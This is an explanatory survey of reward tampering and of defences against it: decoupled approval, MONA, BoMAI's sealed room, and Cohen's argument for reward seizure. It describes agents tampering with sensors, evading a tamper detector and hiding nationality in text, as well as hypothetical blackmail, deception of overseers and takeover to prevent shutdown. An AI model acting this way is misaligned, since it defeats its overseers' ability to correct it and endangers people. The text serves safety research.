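Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes the first, asks the supervisor to evaluate the second, and learns only from that evaluation. The agent always asks about its current state, as in the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. In Everitt and colleagues' earlier work, decoupled feedback concerned a randomly chosen state instead.

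### Why the corruption cancels

No algorithm can learn from feedback that may be corrupt in any way whatever, so Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption only adds to the rating:

observed approval = (true approval of the action asked about) + c(next state).

The added amount c can depend on what the agent did, through the state that follows, but not on what it asked.

Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the register that stores the rating. It currently does each half the time.

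| Action taken | Answer about working | Answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval is reported. An ordinary learner gets feedback on the action it takes, so it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. A decoupled learner gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it tampers half the time, it receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1. If it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9, so the difference is still 1.

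The first algorithm applies this to policy gradients, a standard way of training neural networks by reinforcement. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and π(k | s) is the probability that it picks action k in state s. After asking about k, the agent updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + α × (observed approval of k) × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. The ordinary algorithm is the same, except that k is the action the agent took.

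The proof that corruption cancels takes two steps. Write δ for the true approval of k. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, c is independent of k, and the average update splits into two parts:

E[(δ + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, its average is the sum of π × ∇π/π over all actions, which is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0. The remaining term is the average update the agent would make if nothing were corrupt.

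The corruption cancels only on average. Suppose the agent in the example has one parameter, and raising it makes work more likely. At a 50/50 policy, ∇ log π is 0.5 for work and −0.5 for tampering. Leaving out α, the four equally likely combinations in the table give updates of 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5. These average 0.25, the same as without corruption, while an ordinary learner's updates average −2.25. But when the agent tampers and asks about tampering in the same step, the update of −5 pushes it towards tampering. Large corruptions therefore make learning noisier but don't bias it.

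Uesato and colleagues compared policy gradients with and without decoupling on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of what the simulated supervisor could earn. The decoupled version succeeded on every problem, and the ordinary version succeeded on 35%. For large neural networks, they can't prove that training reaches the best policy, only that the average update is in the right direction.

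### A correction for Q-learning

The second algorithm is a form of Q-learning that bases its estimates on the supervisor's answers. Both the action it takes and the action it asks about are usually the one with the highest estimate. This brings back an incentive to tamper, because the agent's preferences change during training and affect both choices.

Suppose the agent picks tampering 90% of the time in one phase and 10% of the time in a second phase of equal length. Answers about tampering average 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. Answers about working average 10 and 2, so working is ahead by 1 in both phases. But the agent asks about tampering mostly in the first phase, when the register is usually inflated, and about working mostly in the second. Over the whole period, the answers it receives average 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for working.

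This is confounding, the same statistical error that makes a medicine look harmful if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. Importance sampling corrects it by dividing each update by the probability that the agent asked that question, which gives more weight to answers to rare questions. Each phase then counts equally for both actions, and the averages return to 6 and 5. The policy-gradient update doesn't need this correction because ∇π/π already divides by that probability.

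Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the true differences in approval. In a test with the same approvals and corruption as the example, they ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

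The corrected and uncorrected agents receive the same kind of feedback from the same supervisor, yet they can learn opposite behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that knowing the feedback function isn't enough to predict whether an agent will tamper. This is a reason to be cautious with causal influence diagrams, which don't show how a particular algorithm learns.

### Apples behind a locked door

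Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test in REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulator with the movable blocks. In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It rated each action by how much better it was than the average action in that state, and did not specifically penalise tampering. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

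| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often. The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.

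Approval and a one-step horizon accounted for most of the improvement over the standard agent. Without decoupling, they reduced tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%, depending on the agent. These agents had no incentive to seek out a block, but if they passed one on the way to the apples, they would throw it and then continue the task. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. It raised the policy-gradient agent's return by only 0.3, a small change given that returns could vary by up to 1 between training runs.

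The results also depend on the kind of feedback the blocks carry. Some agents learned by imitation, reading from the blocks a number for the action a demonstrator would take. A constant shift doesn't cancel for these agents, because it turns the number for one action into the number for another. They earned about a half or a quarter of what they earned with secure demonstrations.

### Penalising tampering instead

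A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using examples of tampering and honest behaviour. They then reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was not used to train it.

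The detector had worked well on agents that had no reason to evade it, but it failed once an agent trained against it. That agent took longer to start tampering than the standard agent did, but eventually found a way of moving the blocks that the detector often missed. It tampered in 84% of episodes, with an average return of 1.2, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

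Adding the same detector to the agent with secure reward reduced tampering from 6% to 2%. A penalty can therefore discourage accidental tampering in an agent that gains nothing by evading it, which is why Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with decoupled approval. Designers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent.

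### Corruption that depends on the question

The proofs fail if taking an action can specifically raise the rating of that same action. Suppose tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering but nothing to ratings of working. At a 50/50 policy, the average rating is 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so the decoupled learner learns to tamper. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 10p, so an agent that starts with p below 10% would still learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that similar guarantees are possible when such actions are rare, but leave the proof to later work.

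The personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games would break the assumption, because it would raise her ratings of some actions more than others. The assumption would still hold if the assistant only put her in a mood to rate everything highly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks in REALab can't represent a permanent increase in the ratings of particular actions, so the experiments provide little evidence about the addiction case.

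An agent could also finish the task without learning that the blocks move, and if they were too far from the apples, it never discovered tampering. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance to make tampering likely enough to study, so the 18% and 26% for agents without decoupling partly reflect where they put the blocks. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, every approval agent tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The simulated supervisor there had learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep the rates low without decoupling.

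Each reported figure is an average over only two training runs. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the gap between 18% and 6% is probably real for this task. But two runs in one room are little evidence that the result would hold elsewhere.

### What the supervisor has to know

Decoupled approval is hard for the supervisor. She has to judge where an action would lead, and she may never see the result because the agent usually does something else. Rating a plan such as "fetch the mop" is more natural than rating the movement of one motor. But a single plan can involve a long series of movements, some of which might involve tampering, so decoupling matters more when the agent chooses among plans.

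In the experiments, the supervisor could foresee consequences because the experimenters had trained it on the true reward, which designers wouldn't have in the situations the method is meant for. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps and asked a question at each one, which is far more questions than a person could answer. Uesato and colleagues point to other work in which agents learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but that work did not test decoupling.

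A weaker supervisor can make a safety result hard to interpret. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested MONA, another method that trains on approval one step at a time, in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent can block the camera that monitors its work. Small trained classifiers supplied the approval. The agents didn't exploit the camera, but the paper warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach them anything. A low tampering rate is good evidence only if the agent has also learned the task, as the decoupled agents in REALab did.

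### Related tests with language models

Simulating an action's consequences can help a supervisor who can't foresee them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried this with a language model, using an approval signal that they call "conceptually related" to decoupled approval. The model, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, which gave the model an incentive to hide it in the rewritten text.

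They rated each rewritten application by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the copy. The model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more favourable tone, and the copy's decisions followed the tone. This did not happen when a separate language model rated the text without seeing any outcome.

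Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the supervisor rather than on what happens when someone carries it out. The experiment doesn't test decoupled approval itself, since the model received a score for the text it actually wrote. But a supervisor who answered the agent's questions by trying out the actions would face the same problem, because the trial could produce a false result.

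Africa and Ting use "decoupling" for something simpler. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but were rewarded according to an external measure of quality. When the models summarised news articles, their grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 with the self-graded reward and 0.55 with the external one, so decoupling reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it. This supports moving the reward out of a model's reach where designers can, whereas Uesato and colleagues' method is for cases where they can't.

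The assumption that corruption is independent of the question is also harder to defend for language models. A supervisor has to read an answer to rate it, and reading a flattering or misleading answer can lead her to rate it higher. Sending the user one answer and having the supervisor rate another, drawn independently, wouldn't prevent this, because she would still have to read the answer she rates.

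## Short horizons and closed episodes

A myopic agent maximises reward over one step or one short episode and gives no weight to later reward. Tampering usually takes several steps, most of which earn nothing until the last one is done, so a myopic agent has no reason to start. In REALab, approval agents with a one-step horizon tampered far less than the standard agent, even without decoupling.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point per step for sweeping, 2 for mopping and 5 while a cloth covers its dirt sensor. The mop and the cloth are in separate cupboards, and fetching either takes three steps, during which the robot earns nothing. The total reward for each plan depends on how many steps the robot counts.

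| Steps counted | Sweep | Fetch the mop and use it | Fetch the cloth and cover the sensor | Cover the sensor with a cloth it already holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 35 | 50 |

If the robot has to fetch the cloth, it sweeps when its horizon is three steps or fewer and tampers when it is four or more. If it already holds the cloth, it tampers however short its horizon is. Uesato and colleagues likewise suggest that a short horizon may be enough by itself to prevent tampering if every chance to tamper is far from the path an optimal agent would take.

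The short horizon also keeps the robot from mopping for its owner, because mopping is worthwhile only over more than six steps. With a horizon that long, the robot gets more reward from the cloth, so it won't mop at any horizon.

Myopia should also rule out much larger plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a far-sighted agent would have reason to gain power now merely because it might be able to control its reward later, and a myopic agent would lack that reason.

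### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that maximises only the total reward of its current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

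To leave, the operator presses a button that opens the door. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

No information can leave the room while the door is closed, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode has ended, and BoMAI maximizes only the reward from that episode. Suppose that at step 40 of 100 it persuaded the operator to go out and bribe the engineers who maintain the computer. It would lose any reward it could have received in the last 60 steps, and the bribe would come too late to increase its reward for the episode.

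Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it does not seek arbitrary power in the outside world. Such an agent may still try to influence the operator inside the room, because it has reason to give answers that convince him whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could safely correct this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

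"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious problem. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. The paper replies that BoMAI could cause damage only through the operator, so he could prevent it by doing nothing once he left. That may protect the outside world, but it doesn't protect the reward, because a frightened operator could type 1, the maximum reward, before leaving.

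BoMAI has to learn how its room works. Like AIXI, it gives weights to many programs that might describe its environment, which Cohen and colleagues call world-models, but it plans each episode with only the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. The probability of such an episode is

min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain is how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's behaviour. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and it needs the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, to within any margin, however small.

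### Making the agent believe in the room

The sealed room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe this. It might model its reward as the number the operator types, or as the number the computer then stores in memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has observed. Under the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram doesn't prove that an agent will behave well, because the agent plans with its own model of the world.

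They address this with a prior that penalises memory. Each world-model can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which only the room affects the current reward can wait until the episode ends to compute what happens outside. If outside events also affect the reward, the model has to track them during the episode, which should take more cells. Ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of 10 billion when β is 0.1.

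A world-model is benign if the quantity it treats as an episode's reward doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with benign models) → 1.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
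- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room leaks no information.

The proof starts from the fact that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate. By the second assumption, any accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. With a strong enough penalty, BoMAI almost certainly stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one, so its model must be benign.

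The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The second is plausible but largely untested. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't show that every dangerous world-model is larger than the true one.

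"Asymptotically" means that the theorem covers only the long run. It gives no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious, and before then the agent may plan with a model in which power in the outside world brings more reward. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early, perhaps in episodes led by the mentor, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. This should happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

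The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* says that the agent is probably unambitious for its entire lifetime, but that the title claims only what the proof shows. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still makes only informal claims about the early period. Designers can't make the penalty as strong as they like, because a stronger penalty also lowers the true model's starting weight relative to smaller, false ones, so BoMAI would need more evidence before it predicted well.

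The closed episode also limits what the operator can reward. If BoMAI proposes a cancer treatment, the operator has to judge the proposal before anyone has tried it.

### One step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reduces the horizon to a single step. An overseer supplies the missing foresight. At each step the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

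reward for this step + approval,

where approval covers only the action's long-term consequences. If the cleaning robot's overseer adds 3 points for each step towards the mop and none for going to the cloth, going to the mop is worth 0 + 3, compared with 1 for sweeping. Unlike in decoupled approval, she rates the action the robot actually takes.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule for causal influence diagrams to compare the incentives of ordinary and MONA agents. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the reward for the current step and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead her later.

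The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect a long plan to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware, and whose developers penalise it when a scanner finds malicious code. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA the agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the overseer.

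MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one step. The size of a step matters because a language model can write an entire program in one turn. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult if the agent is much more capable than the overseer.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested sensor tampering in the Camera Dropbox grid, which contains two boxes and a hole. The agent observes a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an honest agent gets only one box in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. An honest plan that takes 10 steps would have an observed reward of 0.9. A tampering plan that takes 20 steps would have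 an observed reward of 1.8 but an intended reward of −0.2.

The approval came from a policy that was optimal for the intended reward. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent never blocked the camera. As the experimenters lengthened the horizon, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without tampering, much as the robot's safe horizon depends on its distance from the cloth.

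They also trained small neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the ideal policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In the original paper, only two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera, so 91.5% may not be typical. A further test gives better evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than just keeping it from discovering how to tamper. The experimenters started with a network that always tampered, and training it with MONA made it push in a single box instead.

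Another experiment let a language model write part of its own reward function. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. When asked to remove consecutive duplicates from a list, the model after ordinary training wrote tests that used only an empty list and a program that always returned an empty list. With MONA, it earned less reward from its own tests but did better on hidden tests. The experimenters had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, which makes the setting less natural.

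In the loan task, where the model was supposed to ignore nationality, a decision based on the applicant's finances matched the rewarded decision in 70% of cases. A match earned 1 point and a mismatch earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model earned about that much, and the ordinary model earned more by using nationality.

### What the short horizon costs

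In the loan and programming tasks, agents trained with MONA missed out only on reward that the designers didn't want them to earn. These tasks give little evidence about how much useful performance MONA would lose elsewhere, because the experimenters built them so that planning ahead earned more reward through cheating. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose useful performance when the overseer wouldn't understand a good plan. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer who shared their first impression would not have approved it.

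An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval equals the value of continuing with that expert's policy. The agent can improve on each of the expert's choices, but it can't discover a long strategy whose early steps the expert would consider pointless. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

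The results also depend on good approval. When the experimenters added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With the trained classifiers in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the agent avoided tampering but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, even in the best run. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with hundreds of thousands in the original, and most settings had a single run. Longer training could improve the agent's work or cause the tampering to return.

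### How foresight can return

Approval can bring back the incentive to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA learns that policy, and they present this as evidence that myopic training need not reduce performance. But when the reward is the observed reward, the best policy may be to tamper. An overseer who rated the robot's plans by the points they earned over ten steps would give 35 to fetching the cloth and 14 to fetching the mop.

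MONA therefore works only if the overseer approves actions because she understands why they help. Consulting better forecasters may not give her that understanding. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market for the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

An agent can also start a long plan by accident if the plan's first steps earn high reward. If the mop and the cloth were in the same cupboard, a robot that fetched the mop to gain approval would come within reach of the cloth. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for ways to tamper. That seems right for elaborate schemes, but simple tampering can still be common, as it was among the REALab agents that threw blocks they happened to pass.

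A longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward, either. In one of their examples, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. So they can't prove that a given horizon rules out every plan longer than it.

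When the horizon is several steps long, rewards beyond it can still influence an action indirectly, because the same policy acts at every step. If the agent counts three steps, its choice at step 1 takes account of rewards up to step 3. But that choice also depends on how the agent will behave at step 3, which already reflects rewards up to step 5. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less harmful than ordinary far-sighted training, but they find its effects hard to predict.

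One-step training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose developers gave it a character might tamper for reasons that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Their experiments don't settle whether this would happen, since the language models had only two steps per episode and the longer tasks used small grids.

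An agent that cares only about its own episode might still act to benefit agents in other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from it but gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If a myopic agent expects the next episode's agent to choose as it does, pressing the second button is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points to it, which makes that the better choice even though the first has the higher immediate reward. The post applies similar reasoning to an agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment. Such an agent might deceive its overseers if the expected benefit in deployment exceeded the loss in training.

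## What an agent would do once it controlled its reward

A cleaning robot that has covered its dirt sensor with a cloth gets its full point every minute without cleaning. It might then sit still, which would make it useless but harmless. Or it might guard the cloth, because its owner will probably remove the cloth when she sees the dirty floor. Researchers have made both predictions about far more capable agents. If such agents guard their reward, they may treat anyone who could cut it off as a threat.

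### The case for an idle agent

Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system able to understand and change itself would stop doing anything useful, because it could produce its reward directly. Nobody would then have a reason to pay for it. In another version, which he credits to a 2011 work by Mahoney, the agent finds a simple action that brings immediate reward and repeats it forever. The closest thing to a real case is Eurisko, a program that its creator, Lenat, often found inert in the morning.

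Competition might also eliminate agents that wirehead, because they would stagnate while other machines kept improving and outcompeted them for resources. Yampolskiy thinks this could happen with machines up to about human level, but a superintelligent system might have no rivals.

An agent stops only if its utility has a maximum, if it can reach that maximum soon, and if it loses nothing when the reward later ends. Without a maximum, it always has more to gain. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. The cleaning robot's reward has a maximum of one point a minute, but the robot loses future points if its owner removes the cloth. A robot that wanted only to see a clean reading once would already have finished, and would have no reason to stop its owner from removing the cloth.

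Yampolskiy also describes a consensus that sufficiently advanced agents won't wirehead at all, because they would judge any change to themselves by their current goals. This argument applies to agents with goals about the world, not to agents that maximise the reward they observe.

Yampolskiy doubts the consensus even for those agents. An agent that judged its self-modifications correctly 99% of the time could still make many mistakes, because a superintelligent machine might make trillions of decisions a second. But most of those decisions wouldn't be self-modifications, and a careful agent could refuse any change it was unsure about.

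### A reward maximiser that can die

Ring and Orseau first gave a delusion box to agents that nothing could destroy, so using it carried no risk for them. In a second model, the agent's code is part of the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. This agent is mortal, because the environment can replace its code with a program that no longer pursues the agent's utility.

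Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They analyse a special case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. They also assume that the agent can falsify its reward without losing any other information, so it can still watch for danger. Then

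original code → box set to 1 → reward of 1

simpleton's code → box set to 0 → reward of 0.

The reward is 1 exactly when the code is the original, so the two agents have the same utility function. They also have the same horizon, so their best behaviour is identical. The argument covers only agents that already know their environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of agents that learn.

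The result depends on what happens after the agent's code is gone. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reward would stay at 1 whatever happened to the code, so a reward maximiser that counted this reward would have no reason to protect itself.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the box, and that it could reach one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A survival agent might become timid. In one of their environments, a certain action deletes the agent's program for one step. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would never learn if the action became safe.

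The prediction-seeking agent faces a worse conflict, because it can't see danger while it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only to learn more, so it does not become a pure survival agent.

### The case for seizure

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have reason to take control of its reward. Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

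In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of a badly chosen goal, but two models fit all the agent's past rewards equally well: a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the display, and a proximal model, in which it is the number the camera records.

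The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it lasting control of its reward, which in practice means taking over the world.
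6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control, if it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment. For example, it might hold a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the display reads 0.6. The learning algorithm receives whatever number the camera passes on, so the agent gets a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward is about the signal itself.

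The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal model very unlikely. Suppose the agent gets 0.6 per step honestly, could get 1 per step if the proximal model is right, and has to give up one step's reward to find out. If it gives the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000 and plans for a million steps, the expected gain is about 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400, compared with the 0.6 it gives up. An agent that plans for only five steps would expect to gain at most 0.002, so it wouldn't run the test. At a probability of one in a billion, even the agent that plans for a million steps would expect to gain only 0.0004, so it wouldn't run the test either.

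After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep the camera reading 1 for as long as possible. Cohen says an agent would act to reduce its chance of losing that reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. In an article on The Decoder, he and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as dangers to the camera. More energy could always reduce the risk further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food.

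An interviewer objected that it would be easier for the agent to edit its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this would expect people to notice and shut it down. A long-horizon agent would therefore risk losing future reward if it sat idle while people could still switch it off.

### What extra protection is worth

Suppose an agent controls its reward and gets 1 point at the start of each year until someone shuts it down. The chance of shutdown is 1% a year, but the agent could reduce it to 0.1% by removing everyone able to interfere. With a yearly risk h and a discount factor γ, its expected total is

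1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure the agent would accept to get this protection, if failure meant immediate shutdown and no reward.

| How the agent counts future reward | Expected total at 1% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
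| All years, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 45% |
| All years, γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 7% |
| The next ten years equally | 9.6 | 10.0 | 4% |
| This year only | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Without discounting, each tenfold cut in the yearly risk multiplies the expected total by ten, so the agent never has enough protection. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, and cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds less than 0.01 points.

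Discounting limits what the agent will give up for protection, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking resources from others. If using energy to build a fortress doesn't reduce the agent's reward, even a tiny gain is reason enough to use it. Cohen points out that people intuitively see using energy as a loss, and that it is unclear how to build this intuition into an agent.

The reward in this example is already limited to 1 point a year, so limiting each reward doesn't remove the incentive to seek protection, but limiting the total would. If only the first 10 points counted, the agent would value protection exactly as the ten-year agent does, and would have no use for protection after ten years. If it could write "10" directly into its running total, and nobody could lower the total afterwards, it could stop immediately. This is the idle agent, but designers would have to choose a utility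 function that most reward maximisers don't have.

### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen says the uncertainty about the future lies in his argument's assumptions. One objection to the first assumption is that trial and error can produce a good policy without the agent forming any hypotheses. He accepts this for narrow tasks, but argues that an agent that gets 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game before moving on to the next would have to work out for itself what scores points. Another objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Cohen replies similarly that an agent that learns its goal as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about the goal, and that it could interfere with that observation.

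Designers could deliberately violate the second assumption, and Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates it. He also describes a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. It avoids untried plans, and when every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. This makes it safer, but it may miss good plans that no human has tried.

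Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's task. A chess program can explain its rewards by the rules of chess, so Cohen expects it to ignore the far more complex model that includes the computer and the people around it. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

Another interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would have to send this message through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees when nobody presses the button". This model is more complex than the original, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could make it complex enough for the agent to dismiss.

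A short horizon can make the fourth assumption false, because an experiment then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen's sealed room for an episodic agent is meant to make the fifth assumption false by leaving the agent no way to gain power outside the room before the episode ends.

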